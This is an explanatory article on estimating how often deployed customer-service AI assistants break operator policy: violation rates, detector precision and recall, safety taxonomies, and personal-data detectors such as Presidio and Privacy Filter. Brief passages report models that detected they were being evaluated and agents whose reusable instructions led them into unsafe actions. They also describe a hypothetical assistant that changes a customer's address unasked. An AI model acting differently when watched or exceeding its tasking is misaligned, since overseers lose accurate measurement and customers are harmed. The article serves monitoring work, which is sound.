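# Safety metrics for deployed assistants: detecting leaked personal data, biased output and inappropriate recommendations

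## What is a safety metric for a deployed assistant?

A safety metric for a deployed AI assistant is a number that estimates how often the assistant does something its operator has forbidden. Companies use these assistants to answer customers' questions about orders, accounts or bookings, and increasingly to carry out requests. Each assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. The prohibitions vary by company, but they commonly cover exposing personal data, treating customers unequally, and giving advice the company should not give. Personal data, also called personally identifiable information (PII), is data that identifies a person or that someone could link to one.

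A violation is a reply or action that breaks the operator's written content policy. The violation rate, or prevalence, is the true share of conversations that contain a violation. Suppose a retail bank's assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 1,000 of them contain a violation. The violation rate is 0.1%, but the bank doesn't know this. Its safety metric is an estimate of that rate, based on logs, some automatic checks, some complaints and the conversations that a few people have time to read.

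### Where violations arise

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides this kind of assistant into a model, instructions and tools. The instructions are text from the operator that sets out what the assistant is for, which topics to avoid and when to pass a customer to a person. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, part of its Gemini documentation, lists as one risk of this approach that the model may not follow the instructions. Some tools fetch information, such as a product document or a customer's record, and others take actions, such as sending an email or changing the record.

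At the bank, each part can fail differently. An outdated document about a savings account can lead to a bad recommendation. A lookup can return the wrong customer's record, so that the reply includes a stranger's address. The assistant can also commit a violation through its actions by sending a statement to the wrong person, even if the reply confirming that it was sent contains nothing wrong.

The logs therefore need to record more than the chat. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, the final state of the systems involved. A flight-booking agent may announce a booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Logs this complete also store personal data. Participants at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025 asked how to review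 system logs while preserving privacy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the barriers to monitoring.

### Measuring and intervening

A metric records what happened, while a guardrail is an automatic check that can block a reply, mask part of it or send the conversation to a person. hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* explains that a guardrail typically has a few milliseconds to run because it sits between the model and the customer, and that developers treat its false alarms as bugs because customers see them. It adds that a check used only for measurement can run afterward, in batches, with heavier computation.

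The same software may serve both roles. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes three options for the operator, which are blocking, masking (for personal data only) and a detect mode that only reports what it finds. A second Amazon service, described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, only returns a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets the threshold and decides what happens when a score crosses it, and can run the check on a customer's message, on the assistant's reply, before a tool call or on the tool's output.

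The metric needs evidence that does not come from the guardrail, because a detector (any automatic check) can't count the violations it misses. Suppose the bank's detector catches and blocks 950 of the 1,000 violations. If the bank then runs the same detector over the replies that customers received, it finds nothing, and the dashboard shows zero violations in a month when 50 got through.

Some of that evidence can come from tests before release. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* tracks how often AI agents break safety constraints or policy in simulated airline service. Developers can rerun such tests after every change without risk to customers. But the designers choose the cases, so the failure rate doesn't estimate how often the assistant fails in live use. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a new version of GPT-5 scored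 91% compliant on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen cases likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Rao and colleagues add that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

Live traffic has the right mix of conversations, but it has no labels showing which responses were unsafe, and user complaints are a poor substitute. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation at Pinterest between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to violating content. Complaints would probably be even less reliable at a bank, since a customer whose address was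 disclosed to a stranger may never find out.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and people

A rule is a fixed, hand-written check. It may look for a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row, or compare an action with a database record. Anthropic's example for a refund assistant includes rules that the assistant must have called the identity-verification tool and that the refund must not exceed 100. Rules are fast, need little compute and give reproducible results, and an engineer can see why a rule was triggered. But they miss small variations, such as a card number written in words, and nobody can write a pattern that detects whether a loan is wrong for a particular customer.

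A classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to assign text to categories, usually with a score. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it as a possible violation. Lowering the threshold catches more real violations but also flags more acceptable replies. Google Cloud offers ready-made filters for sexual, hateful, harassing and dangerous content, with adjustable thresholds but little other customization. These filters would presumably miss a polite recommendation of the wrong mortgage.

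An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to decide whether a text meets a written criterion. The bank could supply its policy on investment advice and get a verdict on each reply without collecting training examples. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, allowing it to answer "Unknown", and calibrating it closely against human experts. Agreement between judges and people seems to depend a good deal on the task. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowering patterns in real conversations with LLMs, Claude models rated severity across 50 conversations. They matched the human label exactly about 75% of the time and came within one level more than 90% of the time. Agreement was weaker in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which deals with custom behavioral policies and so is closer to the bank's problem. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level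 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 between the judge and human labelers and 0.73 between the humans. Those labels came from the study's hardest setting, adversarial attacks over several turns, so agreement might be higher on ordinary traffic.

Human reviewers check conversations against the policy, and their labels are the usual reference for the automatic methods. Reviewers also disagree with each other. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Volume is a larger problem, because reading the bank's million monthly conversations at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. Reviewers could read a random sample of 1,000 in about 33 hours, but they would find only one violation on average.

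### What gets counted

The bank's 0.1% is a share of conversations. Suppose each conversation contains five replies, and each bad conversation contains one bad reply. Per reply, the rate is 1,000 in 5,000,000, or 0.02%, and the assistant is no safer for it. Published figures show the same effect. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These figures describe what users wrote, not how the model behaved, but the arithmetic carries over.)

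A detector's error rate also depends on the unit it scores. A detector that wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable replies will wrongly flag about 1% of acceptable five-reply conversations, if its mistakes are independent. But the extra context in a conversation can also reduce false flags. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock guardrail wrongly flagged 10.8% of acceptable cases in one legal test set when given only the user's request, and 4.3% when given the conversation. The share of unsafe cases it caught changed little, from 29.6% to 31.7%.

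Some violations only become visible across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a previous conversation. Similarly, the bank's assistant might confirm to a caller that a named person is a customer, then give the person's town, then the day their salary arrives. A reviewer who saw only one of those replies might pass it. Even so, LLM safety evaluation still mostly judges one turn at a time, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026).

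For an assistant that acts, it is often better to measure the whole sequence of actions, which researchers call a trajectory. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests, with and without reusable instructions for ordinary tasks. They counted a trajectory as unsafe if the agent executed at least one action that broke a safety rule, excluding actions that a guardrail blocked. Of 151 trajectories that were safe without the instructions, 50 became unsafe with them. In 24 of those 50, the agent never completed the harmful task, so a metric based on completed harm would have missed them. The bank's equivalent is an assistant that emails a statement to a fraudster but fails to make the transfer the fraudster wanted. *SafetyDrift* (2026) argues that checking each step in isolation also misses risk that compounds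 over the sequence.

### From flags to a rate

Suppose the bank runs a detector on all 1,000,000 conversations. Its recall, the share of real violations that it flags, is 95%, so it flags 950 of the 1,000 violations and misses 50. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags, is only 1%, but the bank has 999,000 acceptable conversations, so the detector wrongly flags 9,990 of them. That makes 10,940 flags in total. Precision, the share of flags that are real violations, is therefore 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%.

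Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% helps a great deal and still leaves about half the flags false:

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Real violations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptable conversations flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Share of conversations flagged | 1.09% | 0.19% |
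| True violation rate | 0.10% | 0.10% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Like precision, it depends on how common violations are in the material as well as on the detector. On a test set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 acceptable conversations, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate would raise 950 true flags and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. A vendor could honestly report those figures, and the bank would still get a precision of 8.7% in production. Plain accuracy is even less useful here, because a detector that never flags anything classifies about 99.9% of the bank's conversations correctly.

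The general relation is short. With violation rate *v*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

share flagged = *r* × *v* + *f* × (1 − *v*)

When *v* is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of Pinterest views go to violating content and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the measured positives are false. They find that for rare violations, false positives distort the measured rate far more than missed violations do, so they tune their LLM labeler to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping recall above a minimum. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

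Comparing flag counts between types of violation is also risky, because detectors can be much less accurate for some types than for others. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort 6,639 reported incidents into categories of security risk. Precision, the share of labels that were correct, ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. If the bank's detectors are as uneven, the category with the most flags may just be the one with the worst detector.

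Raw flag counts can also mislead about trends. Suppose violations at the bank double to 2,000 in a month. With the false-positive rate still at 1%, total flags rise from 10,940 to 11,880, or about 9%. Now suppose violations stay at 1,000, but a change in how customers phrase things raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Flags rise to 11,939, also about 9%, so someone watching only the count could not tell the two months apart. Converting a flag count into a violation rate requires estimates of the detector's errors, which in practice means human labels.

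## What counts as prohibited content for a customer-facing assistant?

Human labels are useful only if reviewers agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose the bank forbids its assistant to expose personal data, and a reply to an unverified caller mentions a card ending in 4327. One reviewer may label this a violation because it reveals part of the card number, while another may accept it as the ordinary way to identify a card. The bank has to decide in writing whether such replies are violations before anyone can count them.

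### How much reviewers disagree

Published safety categories are typically defined in one or two sentences. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco AI Defense, which builds detectors for such content, had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations twice, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with a far more detailed document, which for harassment ran to over 300 lines. Disagreements between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 over whether a conversation contained harassing content fell from 47 per 1,000 conversations with the paragraph to 1.5 with the detailed document.

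The bank's violation rate is 1 in 1,000. If two judges disagree about 47 conversations in 1,000, the choice of judge affects the metric far more than the assistant's behavior does. Even 1.5 disagreements per 1,000 would exceed the violation rate. Harassment is probably harder to judge than most of the bank's policy, since Berlin and Swanda expect short definitions to settle most questions about data privacy. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake in applying a rule.

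The detailed definitions helped people less than they helped language models. Human annotators read the same long documents and labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. When judging whether the user intended a non-violent crime, three annotators disagreed on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three language models. The document listed piracy as a covered crime, yet three of four annotators did not flag a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda found about 100 similar cases and concluded that annotators had followed their own intuition instead of the written rule. On hate speech, which most definitions cover in a sentence, the human annotators disagreed on only 2.3% of conversations.

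This suggests giving the bank's reviewers a short criterion they can remember and a searchable list of past rulings. An LLM judge can read the whole list every time.

### The four parts of a category definition

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, wrote definitions for 12 kinds of identifier, in order to relabel training data for a detector. Each definition covers the same four points, and their entry for credit card numbers shows what each one does:

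- **Scope** is what belongs in the category. The main card number counts, and so does any part of it that the text identifies as such, so "4327" counts in "My credit card number ends in 4327". The security code does not.
- **Evidence** is what the text must show. It has to identify the digits as a card number. The same sixteen digits after "Your order number is" do not count.
- **Span** is the exact stretch to mark. Here it is the digits alone, without the words that introduce them.
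- **Edge cases** are rulings on recurring doubts. A number that the text presents as a card number counts even if it fails the checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine card numbers pass.

The span that reviewers mark affects the count. If one reviewer marks a whole sentence and another marks only the digits, a program that compares their labels will report a disagreement even though both found the same leak.

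The bank can apply the same four parts to "no investment advice". The scope is any reply that recommends buying, selling or keeping an investment. The evidence is a statement that presents a product, or a type of product, as a good choice for this customer, so a list of fees is not enough. The span is the recommending sentence and the question it answers, because a reply like "Yes, I would" is unclear without the question. An edge case might be a reply that repeats a customer's own plan without comment, which would not count as advice.

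Unequal treatment is harder to mark as a span of prohibited content. A reply that offers a customer only the basic account may look acceptable until someone compares it with what a similar customer received. The span then has to include two or more replies, so a reviewer who reads one conversation at a time cannot mark it.

Few people could list the edge cases in advance. Berlin and Swanda began by merging three existing texts for each category: the public description, the human reviewers' workbook and the instructions inside the labeling software. The texts contradicted each other, for example on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance was harassment. Berlin and Swanda then ran models from different vendors on real conversations and traced each disagreement between the models to the passage that had failed to settle it. An AI system drafted a correction, and a person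 accepted, changed or rejected it. The bank could do much the same with two reviewers and a few hundred conversations.

A definition must also specify whose conduct it covers. Berlin and Swanda label the user's intent separately from the content that appears in the conversation. If a bank customer asks for a neighbor's balance and the assistant refuses, the conversation shows harmful intent but contains no harmful content. The bank would record no violation, though its fraud team may want to see the conversation.

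### Public taxonomies

The bank can borrow from existing lists. The best documented is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies, academics and other organizations. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, set out its 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
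- Nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialized advice, which an organization can switch off where they do no harm.

For each hazard, the standard describes both acceptable and unacceptable replies. Under privacy, a reply may contain publicly available information about a person, but not sensitive, non-public information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address, login credentials or a bank account number. Under hate, a reply may not demean people for sensitive personal characteristics, but it may demean them for their profession or politics. Under specialized advice, a reply may advise on financial, medical, legal or electoral matters if it includes a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check whether a reply contains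 advice and a disclaimer, but not to judge whether the advice is correct.

The AILuminate hazard list does not include bias. The MLCommons FAQ for version 1.1 says the benchmark tests only single exchanges, so it leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, "such as bias". The current MLCommons overview also excludes bias, and in September 2026 the site menu listed AILuminate pages for safety, jailbreaks, agents and multimodal systems, but none for bias. A good AILuminate grade is therefore no evidence that an assistant treats customers equally. For example, the hate category would cover an insult to an ethnic group, but not a pattern of telling customers from that group about fewer products. Ghosh and colleagues do describe a pilot study that compares the sentiment of a model's replies to pairs of prompts differing only in gender.

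Guardrail models have their own taxonomies, and the same label can cover different content in each. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) collects the definitions from 17 taxonomies. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, defines specialized advice as "Responses that contain specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", with no exception for disclaimers. Read literally, this definition covers a reply that suggests an index fund and then tells the customer to consult an adviser. AILuminate would allow that reply. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Chinese-language models, includes occupational discrimination among its eight kinds of discriminatory content, so an insult to someone's profession could be a violation there but acceptable under AILuminate.

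Coverage varies too. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, has categories for hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but none of these covers leaked personal data or bad financial advice. *Opir* (2026) has top-level categories for privacy, regulated advice and bias, with 854 labels at its finest level. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) starts from AILuminate but adds confidential corporate information to its privacy category. The bank therefore learns little from a vendor's "privacy" or "advice" score without reading how the vendor defines that category.

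### What the law counts as personal data

AILuminate's privacy category is much narrower than the legal definition of personal data. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone could pick them out directly or indirectly, for instance by a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier. The information doesn't have to be secret or sensitive, so a customer's job title counts, as does a note that she called on Tuesday.

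Article 9 prohibits organizations from processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, together with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Bank balances are not on the list, although many customers would probably rather reveal their union membership than their balance. But a list of payments may reveal protected information, for example through a monthly union fee or a payment to a fertility clinic.

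The usual American reference is the *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), Special Publication 800-122 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines personally identifiable information (PII) as information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, such as a name, a Social Security number or a date of birth. The definition also covers any other information that is linked or linkable to a person, including medical, educational, financial and employment information. "A balance of 12,480" therefore becomes PII once the conversation ties it to a customer.

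The bank can use these definitions to decide what material to look for, but not to decide whether a reply is a violation. Almost every useful reply from a bank's assistant contains personal data, usually the customer's own, and whether the reply is a leak depends on who receives it.

### Why the bank needs its own policy

The bank's policy has to cover some content that a general taxonomy doesn't. A bank may forbid investment suggestions that a general-purpose assistant is allowed to give, even if they carry a disclaimer, because customers could take them as the bank's own recommendations and the assistant knows little about their circumstances. Accuracy also matters more. For example, a disclaimer doesn't compensate a customer who pays a fee to close a fixed-term account after the assistant told her there wasn't one.

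The policy also has to cover actions. In a draft set of maturity levels for AI agents from MLCommons (2025), the first level concerns whether a system can do its task, the second requires that it "will not act outside its intended tasking", and the third concerns confidential data. If a customer only asked the bank's assistant which postal address was on file and the assistant changed it, that would be a violation even if the new address was correct.

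Elsewhere the policy has to be narrower. A detector that applied AILuminate's privacy rule literally would flag the bank's assistant every time it gave a verified customer her own account number, which the assistant is meant to do.

Some guardrail models allow such changes. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) lets operators extend or narrow the 28 default categories, or define new ones, when they run the model. *SingGuard* (2026) offers a similar choice and requires the model to base each decision on the rules in force at the time. A bank needs to decide what its rules are before either feature can help.

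A private policy prevents outsiders from comparing the bank's violation rate with anyone else's. MLCommons has formed a working group with several banks to develop a shared taxonomy and benchmarks for AI agents in finance. In MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the group argues that safety claims should be tied to a defined context, a defined set of permitted and prohibited actions, and the institution's own controls, rather than reduced to a single, unbounded claim that a system is "safe". In the meantime, the bank can record the nearest AILuminate hazard beside each of its own categories to make at least some of its results comparable.

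### A policy table for the bank

Violations also differ in how much harm they do. NIST's guide sorts personal data into low, moderate and high impact according to what exposure could do to people and to the organization. At the low level the person suffers an inconvenience, such as having to change a telephone number. The moderate level includes financial loss from identity theft, public humiliation and discrimination, and the high level includes loss of livelihood or life. The bank could adapt that scale to all its violations:

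- Level 1: the reply breaks the policy, but the customer is unlikely to suffer more than inconvenience.
- Level 2: someone could lose money, an opportunity or fair treatment, and the bank can probably put it right.
- Level 3: someone could suffer serious financial or physical harm, or harm that the bank can't reverse.

The table applies the policy to one invented reply of each type.

| | Personal data | Unequal treatment | Inappropriate advice |
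|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden reply | Gives a caller another customer's home address | "People from your country rarely get this card" | "Move your savings into our share fund" |
| Its severity | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Response | Block the reply if possible; alert the privacy team the same day | Pass the customer to a person; look for similar replies to others | Send a correction; find out whether the customer acted on it |
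| Allowed reply | Gives a verified customer her own account number | "You must be 18 to open this account" | "The share fund charges 0.4% a year and can lose value" |
| Borderline reply | Tells an unverified caller that the card ending in 4327 is blocked | Mentions only the basic account to a customer who writes in broken English | "Many customers with your balance choose the share fund" |
| Ruling | Forbidden, level 1 | Undecided; compare with replies to similar customers | Forbidden, level 1 |

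Another bank could reasonably rule differently on the borderline replies. The caller in the card case may be the card's owner, but the reply confirms to someone unverified that the card exists and what state it is in. The remark about other customers doesn't tell this customer to do anything, but the bank forbids it because its only purpose in the conversation is to steer her toward the fund. A rule about wording can't settle the basic account case, because the customer may have asked for that account.

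Severity depends on the consequences, so violations of the same kind can differ in severity. Hsu and Berlin note that guardrails often treat types of identifier differently, for example by monitoring phone numbers and blocking tax numbers. In that example, a detector that mislabels a tax number as a phone number will cause the leak to be monitored instead of blocked, even though it found the leak.

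Reporting each level separately also prevents the total from hiding a rise in serious violations. Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 violations in one month are at level 3, and the next month 40 of 900 are. The total has fallen by 10%, but level 3 violations have doubled.

### Harms that nobody listed

One objection to a policy this specific is that it will miss harms its writers didn't foresee. Suppose a customer writes that the bank's fraud team has phoned and told him to move his savings to a "safe account", which is a common scam. He asks how to raise his transfer limit, and the assistant explains the steps clearly and politely. This reply could help the scammer take his savings, even though it exposes no personal data, treats him like any other customer and recommends no investment.

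Berlin and Swanda's first definition of harassment required a real, identifiable target, hostile personal intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of acceptable conversations but missed 26 harassing ones (65%). Of those 26, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians, and six had generic targets, such as "a child" in a request involving bullying. All four human annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several rounds of corrections, the definition still missed 48% of harassing conversations.

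One remedy is an "other harm" category for replies that a reviewer thinks are wrong but can't classify. *Opir* has a similar category, "other_or_uncertain", and Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to send borderline content for further review when they can't decide. At the bank, a senior reviewer could read all the "other harm" replies each week and turn recurring cases into written rules. The reply about the transfer limit might become a fourth kind of violation, "helps a customer carry out a likely scam".

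Reviewers will agree less about "other harm" than about anything else because it has no criterion, so the bank should report it separately from the main violation rate. Each new rule also changes what the main rate measures. If the bank adds the rule about scams in June, violations may rise that month even though the assistant behaves as it did in May. Relabeling a sample of May's conversations under the new policy would show how much of the rise comes from the rule.

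The remedy also works only for conversations that a person reviews. Detectors built for the known categories aren't designed to flag the transfer-limit reply, so reviewers would find it only in a random sample. If 100 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations contain such a reply, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of including at least one. A residual category may well catch a common harm that nobody foresaw, but a rare one could go unnoticed for months unless a customer complains.

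## How do rules and trained models find personal data, and what do they miss?

Exposed personal data is the easiest of the bank's three kinds of violation to detect automatically, because much of it has a recognizable form. An email address contains an @ sign, and a US social security number has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four. Names and home addresses have no fixed form, so a detector has to recognize them from their wording and context. Production systems often combine pattern matching with trained models, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), which compares four kinds of lightweight detector. These methods locate personal data but don't determine whether the assistant was entitled to reveal it to a particular reader.

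### Patterns, context words and checksums

The simplest rule is a regular expression, a pattern of characters that describes a set of strings. One for card numbers might match any sixteen digits, with an optional space or hyphen between groups of four. It would match 4111 1111 1111 1111, but also a sixteen-digit order number.

To tell the two apart, a rule can look for context words, such as "card" or "Visa", near the digits. It can also apply a checksum. The last digit of a genuine card number depends on all the others, and the Luhn checksum tests whether it fits:

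1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubling affects the 4 and seven of the 1s. They become an 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The eight remaining 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. The number 1234 5678 9012 3456 has a total of 64 and fails.

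Passing the checksum is weak evidence that a number is a card number, because about one in ten random sixteen-digit strings passes. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total divisible by 10. If the bank's assistant quoted 50,000 random sixteen-digit payment references a month, about 5,000 would pass. Failing is better evidence that the digits are not a working card number, but a customer who mistypes one digit has still revealed the other fifteen. Hsu and Berlin therefore leave checksums out of their detector and suggest applying them afterward, partly so that an operator can still review masked or mistyped numbers.

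Rules that rely on context words can miss a lot of personal data. Hsu and Berlin searched for such words in AI4Privacy, a synthetic dataset in eight languages, using only examples that both the dataset's own labels and their stricter relabeling counted as personal data. Only 29.3% of the card-number examples contained a word that directly names a card, and 71.2% contained even a loosely related word, such as "payment". A rule that required a direct word would therefore miss about 70% of these card numbers. One German example asks a person to "give us your 6518154446209804" to pay diploma fees. It doesn't mention a card, and the invented number also fails the Luhn check because its total, 76, isn't a multiple of 10.

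Presidio, an open-source detector that Microsoft originally developed, combines rules with a trained model. It uses built-in patterns and checksums to find structured identifiers, and a separate trained model, spaCy, to recognize names and places. Presidio scores each match and discards any below the operator's threshold, so it can discard correct matches. In a deployment that Sabnis (2026) describes, it discarded valid phone numbers because it scored them at 0.40 and the threshold was 0.60. Sabnis fixed such misses by adding patterns with context words and adjusting the threshold, without changing the underlying model.

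### How rules cope with messy text

Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Presidio on text that resembles chat messages. They wrote templates and filled them with invented names and numbers to make 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones. The messy examples included run-on sentences, slang, abbreviations, typos and a mix of English and Spanish. They counted a detection as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the right stretch of text.

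Presidio found every social security number and every IP address in both sets. These identifiers have a rigid format, so a pattern can match them even when the surrounding text contains slang. The templates may have helped, because the social security numbers in the published examples have hyphens. A number that a customer types without hyphens is harder to detect.

Presidio did worse when the format changed. Its recall on card numbers fell from 90% to 70% because odd spacing and missing separators kept the numbers from matching its pattern. It also missed email addresses written like "eugenewalker at example dot com" and phone numbers with extensions. These misses are at least easy to understand, and an engineer can write another pattern for each.

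Rules can also produce many false flags. Presidio found every date of birth in the messy set, but only 49.2% of its date-of-birth flags were right, partly because it labelled bare numbers like "6574" as dates. A bank's replies are full of bare numbers, so an even larger share of this rule's flags would probably be wrong there.

Presidio relies on spaCy to find place names, and its recall for them fell from 72.5% on tidy text to 45.7% on messy text. Some of the misses were due to the test material, because the software that filled the templates invents towns such as "Kellieborough", which no model could have learned. Recall might be higher with real towns, but both sets used invented ones, so the large drop came from the messy text.

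### Labeling every token

A trained model can use the surrounding words to judge whether a number is personal data, and to find names that no pattern describes. OpenAI released one such model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a bank can scan conversations without sending them to another company. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

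Privacy Filter began as an ordinary language model, which predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts text with a classifier and let the model use the words both before and after each point. The resulting token classifier splits the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and scores every possible label for each token in one pass.

The labels show where each item begins and ends. They follow a scheme called BIOES, for begin, inside, outside, end and single. In the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", treating each word as one token, the correct labels are:

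| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| Ben | Begin, person |
| Morgan | End, person |
| lives | Outside |
| at | Outside |
| 12 | Begin, address |
| 3rd | Inside, address |
| St. | End, address |

The eight categories are people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, including "single", which a one-word name would get. The "outside" label brings the total to 33.

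Choosing the best label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these probabilities (invented for illustration) to the two words of the name:

| | Begin | End | Single | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Morgan | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The most likely label for "Ben" is "single" and the most likely for "Morgan" is "end", but "end" can't follow "single". Viterbi decoding compares whole sequences of labels and rejects the impossible ones. "Begin, end" has a probability of 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, and "single, single" has 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, so the method picks "begin, end" and marks the full name as one span. At each token it keeps only the best path to each label, so it doesn't need to list every sequence.

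The decoder also has six settings that make it easier or harder to start, continue or end a span. They serve the same purpose as a threshold in other classifiers. An operator who is worried about leaks can make spans easier to start.

The model can find only data that fits its eight categories, and none of them covers an account balance, a diagnosis or a monthly union fee, though the law may treat all three as personal data. The model may also mask too much. In OpenAI's own example, an email about a product launch, it masks the launch date and a project file number, neither of which seems to identify anyone. Changing what the model treats as personal data requires further training.

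Perplexity, an AI search company, built a similar detector. According to its *pplx-pii-masking*, the model uses nine categories of personal data, which give it 37 labels, and a second classifier scores how sensitive the whole conversation is. The detector handles 4,096 tokens at a time, compared with Privacy Filter's 128,000, so a long conversation might need to be split.

### One detector, very different scores

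OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter achieved token-level scores of 96% F1, 94% precision and 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages. When de Bourcy and colleagues required the detector to match the exact boundaries of each item, F1 fell to 92.6%.

OpenAI reports 97.4% after correcting the benchmark's labels. A language model reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not, and it marked about 10,000 of them as personal data. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Personal data that both the filter and the benchmark had missed would not show up in this review, so the true recall could be lower than 98%.

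The model scores much lower on other datasets. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested it without extra training on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages and counted only exact span matches as correct. The table shows Uppala's results for the English benchmarks and for AI4Privacy, which is multilingual and the closest to OpenAI's own test. GLiNER is another trained detector, and GPT-4o is an older general language model from OpenAI.

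| Test data | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall | Privacy Filter F1 | Presidio F1 | GLiNER F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 86% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Nemotron (many industries) | 46% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Finance | 64% | 49% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medical questions | 32% | 82% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
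| Legal questions | 31% | 81% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The customer support and finance rows are closest to the bank's situation. In customer support, the filter found most of the personal data, but more than half of its flags were wrong. In finance, it found only about half of the personal data. Uppala explains that the filter recognized formatted identifiers in financial text but missed personal details in ordinary prose, such as an employer's name.

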